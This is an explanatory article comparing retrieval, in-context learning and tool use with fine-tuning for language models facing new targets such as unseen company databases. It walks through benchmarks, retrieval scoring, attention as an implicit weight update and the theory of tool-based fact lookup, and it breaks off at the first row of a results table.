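# Retrieval and Tool Use as Alternatives to Fine-Tuning a Language Model on a New Target

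## What does it mean to handle a new instance without training on it?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts the model's weights, billions of numbers that store what it learned and normally stay fixed once people start using it. But many useful tasks involve material that the training text didn't describe, such as a firm's internal code, a patient's record, or a database behind a company login. Developers can give the model the missing information at the time of use, or they can change its weights by training it further on the new material. The better choice depends on what the model was missing, and a test that shows this needs careful design.

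### A database the model has never seen

Suppose an analyst asks an AI system to compare the revenue growth of her company's ten best-selling products over two fiscal years. To get the figures from the company's database, the system has to write a query in SQL, the standard database query language. Any current model can write SQL, but it lacks the company-specific facts this query depends on, such as which table holds revenue, whether "revenue" includes refunds, and when the fiscal year begins. In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,066 questions of this sort from the logs of real business users and found that 96% required knowledge absent from both the question and the schema, the database's list of tables and columns.

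The company's database is an *instance*, one of a family of cases that share a task but differ in their details. The instance on which the model must now perform is the *target*. *Cross-instance generalisation* means performing well on an instance that was not used in training.

The task can be written as y = f(x, c), where x is the question, y is the correct output (in the example, a query that returns the right figures) and c is the details of the instance, such as column names, stored values and the finance department's written rules. Analysts at two companies can type the same question and need different queries because c differs. Liao and colleagues split c into a schema and a business document, which averages between 3,600 and 5,300 tokens depending on the department (a token is a word or a piece of one). They count a query as correct if it returns the same result as an expert's query,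 ignoring row order.

A model with weights θ can use c in two ways. *Conditioning* keeps θ fixed and places a part s of c in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The answer is then f(x, s; θ). *Updating* trains the model further on material from c, producing new weights θ′, and the model answers from the question alone, giving f(x; θ′). Conditioning uses the same weights for every company, while updating requires training on each new database, either separately or together with others.

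Kobayashi, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Read Once (YORO)*, updated a model's weights to store information about databases. They had one language model write SQL queries for the target database, discarded those that failed to run, and had it write a matching English question for each of the rest. Then they trained a second model on the pairs. That model receives only the question and the database's name, which averaged 47 tokens in the benchmark with the largest databases, compared with 1,979 for a detailed schema prompt. On a standard set of public databases, their version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 78.5% of questions correctly. The same model trained to read the schema in its prompt scored 80.2% with a detailed schema and 76.1% with a bare one. So weights can hold a modest schema about as well as a prompt can, at least when someone creates training data for it.

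### Ways of conditioning and ways of updating

*In-context learning* is the simplest form of conditioning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, gave the model up to a few dozen worked examples in the prompt, followed by a new case to complete, without changing any weights. Researchers now also use the term for putting documents in the prompt. For the analyst's question, the prompt could include the schema and the reporting rules.

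A company with thousands of documents cannot paste them all into the prompt. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) searches the collection for passages relevant to the question and adds those to the prompt. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, describes RAG as the default for enterprise systems that answer questions about private documents, but notes that if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will quote it. In *tool use*, the model writes a call, such as a database query or a command to run a program. Ordinary software executes the call, and the result is added to the prompt before the model continues. An agent, which is a model that works through many such steps, can inspect the company's tables itself instead of relying on someone's description of them.

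*Fine-tuning*, the usual way to update a model, resumes training on a smaller set of chosen examples. When the model is fine-tuned on the target, those examples come from the new instance. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute, so many teams use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to chosen layers. This cuts the number of trainable values by a factor of a hundred to a thousand.

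As a model processes a prompt, it computes two vectors for each token in every layer, a key and a value. It stores these in the *KV cache* and attends to them while producing its answer. Whatever the model has taken from a document in its prompt is in this cache, so clearing the cache removes that information and leaves the weights θ unchanged. Because the cache is a block of numbers, researchers can also save it, shrink it or train it, which gives them something between a prompt and a weight update.

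### How new is new?

Answering a new question about a database seen in training is much easier than answering a question about a new database, and older tests of text-to-SQL (turning a question into a SQL query) mostly measured the easier task. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested both by dividing the same collection of about 10,000 questions in two ways. The first division was random, so questions about one database could land in both the training and test sets. The second was by database, with 146 for training, 20 for development and 40 for the test. TypeSQL, a system of that period, got 33.0% of queries exactly right under the random division but only 8.2% on new databases. SQLNet dropped less, from 18.3% to 12.4%, and so outperformed TypeSQL on new databases. TypeSQL made heavier use of column names, and Yu and colleagues found that every system they tried was much worse at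 selecting columns on new databases.

A new target may be a new instance of a familiar task or a new kind of task. *Mind2Web* (2023), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, has three test sets: new tasks on websites seen in training, new websites in domains seen in training, and websites in two domains left out of training. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of agents trained by trial and error, formally defines cross-domain testing as testing only in environments that were not used in training. It counts unseen tasks within a training environment as in-domain.

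One kind of novelty can occur without the other. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in a simulated household where the rules stay the same but the job changes, so an agent trained to clean an object may have to heat one. The researchers trained on easy task types and tested on hard ones because the official held-out tasks were too similar to the training tasks. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning already succeeded 94.1% of the time on those official tasks. Interpreting a result on held-out tasks therefore requires knowing what the researchers held out.

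### Facts, procedures and skills

A model that fails on the company database may lack a fact. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from private data warehouses that public models cannot have seen, gives an example in which a user asks about rooms in the "Stata building". The table of rooms identifies buildings only by numeric keys, so the query has to filter for key 32. The model cannot get that number from knowing SQL. It has to look in a separate table of buildings and work out that the entry for the Ray and Maria Stata Center is the right one.

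The model may instead lack a procedure, such as which adjustments the finance department makes before it reports revenue, and in what order. Like facts, procedures can be written down for the model to consult. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without written procedures, and the procedures raised performance by an average of 16.6 percentage points without any training. The gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points across 18 configurations, and concise instructions worked better than exhaustive documentation. Researchers call these written procedures "agent skills", which *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes as procedural knowledge packaged for reuse. The name is unfortunate here because a model can have a written procedure without being able to carry it out.

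That ability, called *skill* from here on, is the third thing a model may lack. Examples are writing several hundred tokens of correct nested SQL and, on a smaller scale, keeping to a required output format, such as a single answer letter or a formula that a program can evaluate. Results from Liao and colleagues suggest how much difficulty can remain once a model has the information it needs. Their best system, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, got 6.8% of questions right from the question and schema, 15.9% with the business document added, and 21.4% when experts had picked out the relevant rules for it. On a sample of 212 questions, those same rules raised human experts' accuracy from 33.5% to 84.0% and the agent's from 6.1% to 20.3%. Missing information accounted for most of the experts' difficulty but left a large part of the agent's unexplained, though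 the experts presumably also had a background in business reporting that the rules did not contain.

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a finer, four-part division from education research: factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive knowledge. Metacognitive knowledge is knowledge of which strategies work and how far to trust a given piece of information. The coarser division is more useful for choosing between a prompt and a weight update, because it separates what someone could write down from what takes practice. The border between the two is not sharp. The paper cites work in cognitive science according to which people acquire skills by turning stated knowledge into procedures, and one model may follow a format from a single sentence of instruction while another has to practise it.

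### Training on other instances

"No fine-tuning on the target" rules out less than "no fine-tuning" does. A model that was never trained on the analyst's database may have been trained on a hundred other companies' databases, with each schema in the prompt, and learned from them how to read a schema and build a query. That training teaches a general skill, so the facts about the target still have to be supplied in c.

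In the YORO results, the models that read the schema in their prompts were fine-tuned too, so the scores of 78.5% against 80.2% compare training to use a schema with training to remember one, not training with no training. Kobayashi and colleagues also trained the model that remembered on examples from other databases, mixed in with the synthetic ones.

The same idea extends to search results. In *retrieval-aware fine-tuning*, developers train a model on other instances or tasks with retrieved material already in the prompt, so that it practices using such material. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues do this with records of past attempts. They train the agent only on the easy task types, then give it relevant records on the hard ones without updating its weights further. An experiment can therefore involve three models: the original, one trained on other instances, and one trained on the target.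 If a report mentions only "the fine-tuned model", readers can't tell whether it was trained on other instances or on the target.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of the two routes should start both from the same pretrained model, the *backbone*. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, found that most earlier studies had compared in-context learning in very large models, such as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with fine-tuning in models as small as 350 million parameters. When they used one family of models at matched sizes, with equal numbers of examples, the supposed advantage of in-context learning on unfamiliar test data largely disappeared. The problem persists in industry reports. Soni, Chourasia and colleagues (2026), in *Schema on the Inside*, describe a cricket-statistics service in which a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, with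 the schema in its weights, returned the right data for 92.5% of the queries that ran. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a 17,000-token prompt, did so for 89.4%. This gave the company a good reason to switch, particularly as its schema does not change, but it doesn't show how much of the gap came from the route and how much from the model.

A fair comparison also gives both routes the same source material. In the YORO experiment, the detailed and bare schema prompts differ by 4.1 points on the same backbone, a larger gap than the one between either prompt and the model that memorised the schema. How much of c a method gets can therefore matter as much as where the method puts it. *Where Should a Document Live* (Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) comes close to an ideal design, because every method trained in it learns from the same synthetic questions and answers about the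 same documents.

They also run a baseline with no document, which shows how much a model could answer from what it already knew or could guess. Averaged over five sets of questions, Qwen3-8B scored 24.9 with only the question and 73.6 with the right document in the prompt. The baseline was 2.9 on corporate earnings reports but 37.5 on fictional patient records. The model could not have known anything about these patients beforehand, yet it scored well above the 20 expected from blind guessing among five options. Without the baseline, a reader could wrongly attribute those points to the method being tested.

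Experimenters should also state whether they supply the right document or rely on a search to find it. In a *gold-document* test, they supply the document that contains the answer, so search errors cannot affect the result. When a search retrieves the documents, it may miss the right one or return *distractors*, passages that do not contain the answer, so a method that does well on gold documents may do worse. In the tests by Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues, LoRA modules trained on single documents scored 74.3 on technical-support questions when the experimenters picked the module for the gold document, and 57.4 when a search picked it.

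Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues gathered published success rates on the household benchmark for systems built on Qwen 2.5-7B. Earlier fine-tuned systems, several of them elaborate, scored between 66.4% and 85.1%, while the group's own plain LoRA run reached 94.1%. The group acknowledges that set-ups differ between papers, so the gap is only indicative. Still, a new retrieval method that beat a 70% fine-tuning baseline might have beaten only a careless training run, and a fine-tuning method might likewise have beaten only a hastily written prompt.

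The scoring method can also bias the comparison. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, which took place after its training data ended. Accuracy was 81.3% after fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, 65.4% with retrieval, and 32.0% after further training on the raw articles, compared with 27.6% for the unmodified model and 25% for chance. But the model fine-tuned on questions had an added output layer for picking one of four options, while the others were scored on whether they assigned the highest probability to the correct letter. Yang and colleagues warn that this kind of training can mix learning facts with learning the form of the test. Training on the raw articles also helped so little that it is hard to attribute the whole 81.3% to new knowledge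 about 2024.

Finally, a comparison should check how the update affected the model's other abilities. Further training can erode them, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*, which won't show up in a test confined to the target. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues therefore test their adapted models in four unrelated areas (school mathematics, programming, following instructions and general knowledge) and compare the scores with those of the original model. Their study covers documents and the facts in them, but they did not test whether the same methods can teach a skill.

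## How does a model with fixed weights use documents it is given or finds?

A model with fixed weights receives only the search results placed in its prompt, so its answers depend on how the search works as well as on how the model uses those results.

### From a collection to a prompt

Before anyone asks a question, RAG software splits every document into *chunks*, passages short enough for several to fit in a prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave RAG its name, split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Chunk size is a compromise, because a short chunk that mentions "the adjustment described above" may be useless without the paragraph before it, while a long one mixes topics and takes up more of the prompt.

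When a question arrives, the system scores the chunks against it. The standard keyword method, BM25, adds up a score for each word t of the question q that occurs in a chunk d:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·|d|/L))

Here f is the number of times t occurs in the chunk, |d| is the chunk's length, L is the average length, and k₁ and b are constants that the developer sets. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is large for words found in few chunks, so "refunds" counts for more than "the". A tenth occurrence of a word adds less than the first, and a chunk gains little from being long. The method is old and needs no training, but *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it often beat early neural search models on kinds of text those models had not trained on.

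BM25 will miss a rule about "returned merchandise" if the analyst asks about "refunds". *Embedding* search is meant to catch such cases. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and is trained to give a question and the passages that answer it similar vectors. The score is usually the dot product of the two vectors or the cosine of the angle between them. Because a chunk's vector doesn't depend on the question, software can compute all the chunk vectors in advance and store them in an *index*. When a question arrives, the software computes its vector and searches the index for the nearest neighbours. Most large indexes use an approximate search, which checks a small fraction of the stored vectors and occasionally misses a close match.

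Keyword and embedding searches often find different relevant documents, so many systems run both. Their scores are on different scales, so a system can combine their rankings instead. In *reciprocal rank fusion*, a chunk gets 1/(60 + r) from each list it appears in, where r is its rank in that list and 60 is the customary constant, and the system sorts chunks by their totals.

The system then keeps the k best chunks, often after a second, more careful scoring step. A *cross-encoder* is a network that processes the question and a chunk together, so it can detect details such as the wrong fiscal year. It can't compute anything in advance, so it is too slow for millions of chunks, and developers normally use it to rerank a shortlist. *Derivation Prompting* (2026) used a collection of fewer than a hundred chunks, small enough to run a cross-encoder on all of them, and the cross-encoder consistently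 beat embeddings.

Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, measured the effect of such additions using NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Reranking the top 20 results raised the average score on a set of finance questions and a forum about English grammar from 45.5 to 48.0. The average reached 49.5 when a language model also rewrote each query as a short imagined answer, which tends to resemble the target passage more than a question does. Rewriting without reranking was less dependable, raising the score on a fact-checking set from 66.2 to 81.1 but lowering it by about two points on the finance questions and three on the forum.

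Finally, the system writes a prompt containing an instruction, the selected chunks and the question, and the model answers.

### The original formula and what replaced it

Lewis and colleagues did not put all the chunks into one prompt. They had the model answer from each chunk separately and then averaged the results. If x is the question, y an answer and z a retrieved chunk, then

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) p(y|x, z),

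where the sum runs over the top k chunks (five or ten in training). The *retriever* supplies p(z|x), the probability that z is the right chunk, which is proportional to the exponential of the dot product between the chunk's vector and the question's. The *generator*, the language model, supplies p(y|x, z). Suppose there are two chunks with retrieval probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the generator gives an answer probability 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other. The answer's overall probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A variant of the formula takes the sum anew for every token, so that different words of an answer can draw on different chunks.

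The formula also let Lewis and colleagues train the retriever without labeling the correct chunk. If a chunk made the right answer more likely, training raised that chunk's retrieval probability. They trained the generator and the question encoder together in this way but kept the chunk encoder fixed, because changing it would have meant rebuilding the index. With a 400-million-parameter generator, the system gave exactly the right answer to 44.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. An 11-billion-parameter model that answered from its weights alone got 34.5%. When no retrieved chunk contained the answer, the system was still right 11.8% of the time because the generator could use the knowledge in its own weights.

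Most current systems drop the sum, put all k chunks into one prompt and compute p(y|x, z₁, …, z_k), usually with a retriever and a generator that were not trained together. This lets the model combine facts from different chunks, which the per-answer formula can't do because each of its terms uses only one. The question about the Stata building requires this, since the building's name and its rooms are in separate tables. But the retrieval probabilities are lost, so the prompt presents doubtful and good chunks in much the same way, and the model has to determine which to rely on. The change also affects comparisons with fine-tuning, because the 2020 system used retrieval-aware fine-tuning, whereas a current one may involve no training at all.

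### Reading everything or retrieving parts

If the whole collection fits in the model's context window, the maximum length of its prompt, a developer can skip retrieval and paste in everything. No relevant document is missed by a search, but the model must process the whole collection. Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows faster than the length of the prompt. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports that, in earlier comparisons, full prompts were generally more accurate but substantially more expensive. It also cites evidence that one well-tuned retrieval step can match elaborate multi-stage pipelines given the same number of tokens.

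Newer results are mixed. *LongR* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning to reason over long prompts. The model beat ordinary RAG and two 7-billion-parameter search agents on LongBench v2, a set of hard questions about long texts. The paper's explanation is that passages resembling the question may omit the surrounding text needed to connect the evidence. That is plausible, but the comparison is also between a model trained to read long texts and models trained for other things.

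*UNREAL* (2026) improved results on long prompts by using a frozen model's internal representations to select relevant parts of the prompt before answering. On NoLiMa, where the question shares few words with the passage that answers it, accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose from 1.0% to 24.83%. On LV-Eval, another long-text benchmark, the score at 256,000 tokens rose from 49.97% to 54.66%. Selection also reduced computation for prompts longer than about 32,000 tokens.

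The two results are compatible if selection helps when only a few sentences are relevant to the answer and hurts when the answer depends on many parts of the text. A collection can also be too large for the context window, which makes selection necessary. *CorpusQA* (2026) includes collections of up to 10 million tokens, longer than any context window available when the benchmark appeared. Its questions often draw on evidence from all over the collection, so a retriever has to return many chunks to cover that evidence.

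### How a prompt can act like a weight update

Once text is in the prompt, the model uses it through *attention*. Each layer compares a query vector for the current token with the stored key of every earlier token, then adds up those tokens' values, giving more weight to closer matches. Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, write this as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so even irrelevant tokens get some weight. A token that scores 8 receives about 75% of the weight when a thousand others score 0, but only about 3% when a hundred thousand do. Ram and colleagues sharpened the weights by dividing the scores by 0.4, which improved results on long prompts, but the model benefited most when it was trained that way from the start.

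Attention can do more than copy. In a simple case it does the same calculation as a step of training. Suppose the task is to predict a number y from a vector x by the rule w·x, and the prompt contains examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n). The squared error on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²,

and its gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, is Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i. Start with w = 0. Every prediction is then zero and the gradient is −Σ y_i x_i. One step of size η against the gradient gives w = η Σ y_i x_i, so the prediction for a new input x is

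w·x = η Σ y_i (x_i·x).

A *linear attention* layer is attention without the softmax. If each example has key x_i and value η y_i, and the query is x, the layer multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query and adds up the results, which gives η Σ y_i (x_i·x) again. The layer therefore makes the same prediction as the trained model without changing any weights or computing w.

For example, let x₁ = (1, 0), y₁ = 2, x₂ = (0, 1), y₂ = −1 and η = 1. One gradient step gives w = 2(1, 0) − 1(0, 1) = (2, −1), so the prediction for the query (1, 1) is 2 − 1 = 1. Attention gives the same prediction, since the query's dot product with each key is 1 and the weighted sum of the values is therefore 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1. One step fits both examples perfectly only because the two inputs are at right angles and have length one. If they were not at right angles, one step would generally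 leave some error.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out attention weights that perform such a step. They then trained linear attention layers on many small regression problems and found that the layers arrived at nearly the same solution. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that it is the best a single linear layer can do when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Each training problem had its own hidden w, so the layer could not memorise an answer. It learned a procedure for finding w's predictions from whatever examples the prompt contained, which is a small, exact case of cross-instance generalisation.

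A more general equivalence holds for the layers of real models. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the fact that an attention layer feeds its output to an ordinary network layer with a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for some token without the document in the prompt, and a + δ the output with it. Then

W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a, with ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ/|a|²,

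since aᵀa = |a|². The document has the same effect on that token as adding ΔW to the weights. ΔW is one column multiplied by one row, the smallest kind of update that LoRA can make. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the more complicated layers of Google's Gemma models.

The resemblance to fine-tuning is limited, because the model never computes the weight update ΔW, which differs for every token and lasts only as long as the prompt. As Dherin and colleagues point out, the equivalence also holds for a network with random weights, so it can't by itself explain why a good document produces a good answer.

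Large models also do not behave as if they were running gradient descent on their prompts. In the worked example, swapping the two examples does not change the result, because a sum does not depend on order. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, gave LLaMA-7B, an open language model, prompts containing eight examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities changed with the order. They also calculated that the hand-built solution would require more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. These findings are evidence against the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent, but they do not affect the equivalence with ΔW.

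Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the regression result to retrieval in *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their simplified RAG system predicts y = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂, where x₁ represents the question and x₂ comes from the retrieved documents. A gradient step on the squared error changes both matrices, which shifts the prediction for a new question by ΔW₁x₁ + ΔW₂x₂. They proved that one linear attention layer can produce exactly this shift. They do not offer the proof as a literal account of large models, because real models are deep and nonlinear, and because a real retriever makes an all-or-nothing choice of documents, which the equation replaces with a smooth function. When they added nonlinear layers and tested on real data, the match with gradient descent remained fairly close for bicycle rentals but weakened for California house prices, where extreme values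 dominate the dot products.

They used the theory as a design guide instead. They trained a small network that takes three solved examples with retrieved documents and predicts the LoRA update that a few steps of gradient descent would have produced. The language model and the retriever stayed frozen. With Qwen 2.5-7B and an embedding retriever, average exact-match accuracy over seven question sets was 32.6% for ordinary RAG, 34.2% with a fixed LoRA module trained to use retrieved text, and 36.7% when the predicted update was added to that module. The gain from the predicted update is modest, but it also appeared on the two question sets not used in training. Even when the documents stay the same, there is evidently room to improve how a model uses them.

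### Searching, reading and searching again

A single search works only if the question contains the words or ideas needed to find its answer. The Stata question lacks the building's numeric key, so it takes two searches. *ITER* (2026) traces repeated searching to WebGPT, ReAct and IRCoT, early systems in which the model could read the results of one search before making the next. A model that searches this way writes queries partway through its work. A retriever built for stand-alone questions may not suit these queries, so *Agentic-R* (2026) and *ITER* both train retrievers for them.

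*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) examines scientific questions on which a model may do better by alternating between retrieval and reasoning than by receiving all the annotated evidence at once. Researchers usually treat providing this evidence, known as gold documents, as the upper limit for retrieval.

A model given control over retrieval may not use that control. Ferrazzi and colleagues compared their fixed pipeline with an agent that could either search or answer. The agent wrote better queries, averaging 55.6 on NDCG@10 across four datasets, against 52.8 for automatic rewriting. But it searched again only 10% of the time, and when it did, 53% of the documents were the same as before. On the finance and grammar sets it scored 43.9, below even plain retrieval. On the fact-checking set, its recall of 49.3% implies that it didn't search for about half the claims it should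 have looked up.

Stronger models with more freedom have done much better. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions about a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. With an embedding retriever as its search tool, the model answered 69.0% of the questions correctly for $1,440. When it searched the raw files from a command line, using programs such as *grep*, which finds text matching a pattern, it answered 80.0% correctly for $1,016.

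Finding more documents explains only part of the difference. The command-line agent correctly answered 176 questions that the other agent missed, and missed 76 that the other agent got right. The retriever had found all of the gold documents for 59 of those 176 questions and none of them for just 34. A command-line agent can search inside a document, check an exact phrase and then search for a name it finds there, whereas a retriever returns a ranked list of excerpts.

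Some of the 11-point gap may come from the surrounding software, since the command-line version ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the other did not. When Sen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 with grep on 116 questions about long chat histories, it scored 93.1% in their own agent software and 76.7% in Claude Code. Grep beat embedding search by 1.7 to 23.3 points in all ten combinations of model and software when results went straight into the prompt. When the software saved results to a file for the model to open, embedding search won in five of the ten. Their own software also began every session with 15 results from embedding search, so its "grep-only" scores did not come from grep alone.

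A simpler test by Li and colleagues supports their main finding. A minimal agent on a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, answered 61% of 100 questions using only grep and file reading, compared with 45% for the same model with the embedding retriever. Both setups made about the same number of calls. But in *Keyword search is all you need* (2026), an agent without an embedding index generally scored slightly below ordinary RAG.

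Searching raw files also gets harder as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled their collection to 200,000 documents by adding irrelevant ones, Sonnet's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and its average number of calls per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. An agent with access to both an index and a command line can use the index to narrow a large collection quickly and the command line to examine what is left.

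## What can tools supply that a retrieved passage cannot?

Besides searching files, a model can use tools to get information that no retrieved passage could supply, however good the search. It can have software calculate an answer that no document contains, or run a query to check a guess about the data.

### The tool loop

The prompt lists the available tools and gives each one's name, purpose and arguments. The model writes its calls in an agreed format, and software runs each one and adds the result to the prompt. If hₜ is the text in the prompt at step t, zₜ the model's call and oₜ the result, then

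hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, zₜ, oₜ).

The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a tool call. The weights don't change during the loop, so any new information about the target is in h.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) formally defines tool use and distinguishes single-turn use, in which the model makes one call before answering, from interactive use, in which it can make a call at any point. Plain RAG resembles single-turn use, except that the surrounding software starts the search. The definition also allows a tool to keep state, so one call can change what later calls return. For example, a program can create a temporary table and then query it.

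A useful set of tools can be small. In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave agents seven tools for answering questions about a company's data. One lists the tables, and three search the tables, the documents and a glossary of business terms. Two others open a schema or a document, and the last runs read-only SQL queries.

### The analyst's question, step by step

Suppose the analyst's company gives its model these seven tools, and she asks it how revenue from the ten best-selling products grew between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. The database below is invented, but its pitfalls are common.

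The model lists the tables and gets 60 names, including `products`, `refunds`, `sales_lines` and `sales_lines_old`. It searches the documents for "revenue" and finds a finance memo that defines revenue as sales minus refunds, excludes cancelled orders and starts the fiscal year on 1 February. It then reads the columns of `sales_lines` and a few sample rows. Each row is one product on one order, with an amount, a date and a status of 1 or 4. A glossary search shows that 4 means cancelled. Every call so far has looked up a fact, and a retriever with a good index could have supplied most of the same text.

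There are two sales tables, though. The name `sales_lines_old` suggests a retired copy, but the table might hold the earlier of the two years. To check, the model queries the first and last dates in each table. `sales_lines` runs from 2019 to yesterday and `sales_lines_old` from 2019 to March 2025, so the first table covers both years, and adding the second would count many sales twice.

Next the model writes a query that subtracts `refund_amount`, a column name it guessed, and the database returns an error because no such column exists. The model looks up the columns of `refunds`, finds that the right one is `amt`, and corrects the query, which now runs.

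A query that runs can still be wrong. If a sale has several refunds, joining the sales and refunds tables repeats the sale once for each refund. A $100 sale with two $10 refunds then counts as $200 − $20 = $180 instead of $80. The database returns no error, so the model has to check for the problem unprompted, for example by testing whether any sale appears more than once after the join. If one does, the model rewrites the query to add up each sale's refunds before joining.

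For the final query, the database adds up several million rows, ranks the products and calculates each one's growth. If the top product brought in $400,000 in fiscal 2024 and $460,000 in fiscal 2025, its growth is 60,000/400,000 = 15%. "Best-selling" could refer to units or to revenue, and nothing in the files settles which, so the model should tell the analyst which it used.

A retriever could have found the 15% only if someone had already written it down. In the company data that Zhang and colleagues generated, no report contained the answer for 68.0% of the tasks that asked for a single figure, so the model had to query the database.

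### Facts in the weights and facts behind a lookup

There is a theoretical argument for using tools even to look up plain facts. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat et al., 2025) compares a model that memorises a database with one that learns to query it. Each fact in the database consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person's name, "birthplace" and "Germany".

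The first result is a counting argument. Let there be N people, and let attribute a have |Vₐ| possible values. If any combination of values can occur, the number of possible databases is (Π |Vₐ|)ᴺ, where the product runs over the attributes. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings. One setting gives one set of answers, so a kind of model that can memorise every possible database needs at least as many settings as there are databases. Taking logarithms gives

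P ≥ (N/b) Σ log₂|Vₐ|.

The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of people. The experiments used 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, so the facts about each person amount to about 31 bits. Earlier measurements cited by Houliston and colleagues suggest that language models store about 2 bits per parameter in practice. At that rate, storing the facts about one person takes about 16 parameters, or about 4 per fact.

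The second result, also proved by Houliston and colleagues, is that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer every such question about every such database if it can query the database, and that its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people. In their construction, the model identifies the attribute from the wording of the question, writes the matching call, copies the person's name into it, and copies the returned value into the answer. None of these steps requires the model to store facts about the person.

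The proof assumes that questions follow fixed templates, that the wording identifies the attribute, that texts stay under a maximum length, and that the database returns the right value whenever the call is well formed. It shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them. The facts still take up space, but that space is in the database and isn't included in the parameter count.

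Houliston and colleagues measured the model size needed in practice by training two-layer models from scratch, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, and recording the smallest that recalled at least 95% of the facts. For models that memorised the facts, the minimum size grew by about 8.14 parameters per fact, roughly twice the estimate above, but for models with the lookup tool, it stopped growing at around 1,000 facts.

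Below that point, the models with the tool had mostly memorised their training database, and on a new database they did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. Above that point, they had learned to write a lookup, and their accuracy held up on databases whose facts they had never seen. So training with a tool produced generalisation to new databases only when the training data contained too many facts for memorising to be the easier solution.

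The capacity limit is unlikely to matter for a single company's schema. At 8 parameters per fact, a model with 8 billion parameters would have room for about a billion facts. Related facts also take less space, as the experiments showed when members of a family shared a birthplace, address and occupation. The limit is tighter for a LoRA module, which has far fewer values to train.

Forgetting is a more practical concern. Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models, from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on 500 to 50,000 made-up facts, then tested them on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four ways to continue a text. Models that learned to use the tool kept almost all of their original accuracy, while those that memorised the facts lost some, especially the small ones. Even the larger models that memorised declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Learning the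 call format took fewer than 20 training steps regardless of the database's size, while memorising took longer as the database grew. The models that memorised could, however, answer without waiting for a lookup.

These results cover looking up one stored value, which a good retriever can also do. They support keeping facts outside the weights, but they don't measure abilities that tools have and retrieval lacks, such as adding up a column or checking a guess.

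### Databases absent from training

The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closer, because it gives the same models progressively more access to the same data. The researchers simulated businesses day by day, including policy changes and database migrations, to produce seven sets of company data with 256 tasks. The largest set has about 1,400 tables and about as many documents. Two of the seven sets borrow the table structure of well-known public databases but have new business rules. This table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

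| What the model can use | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 33.3 | 41.9 | 54.6 |
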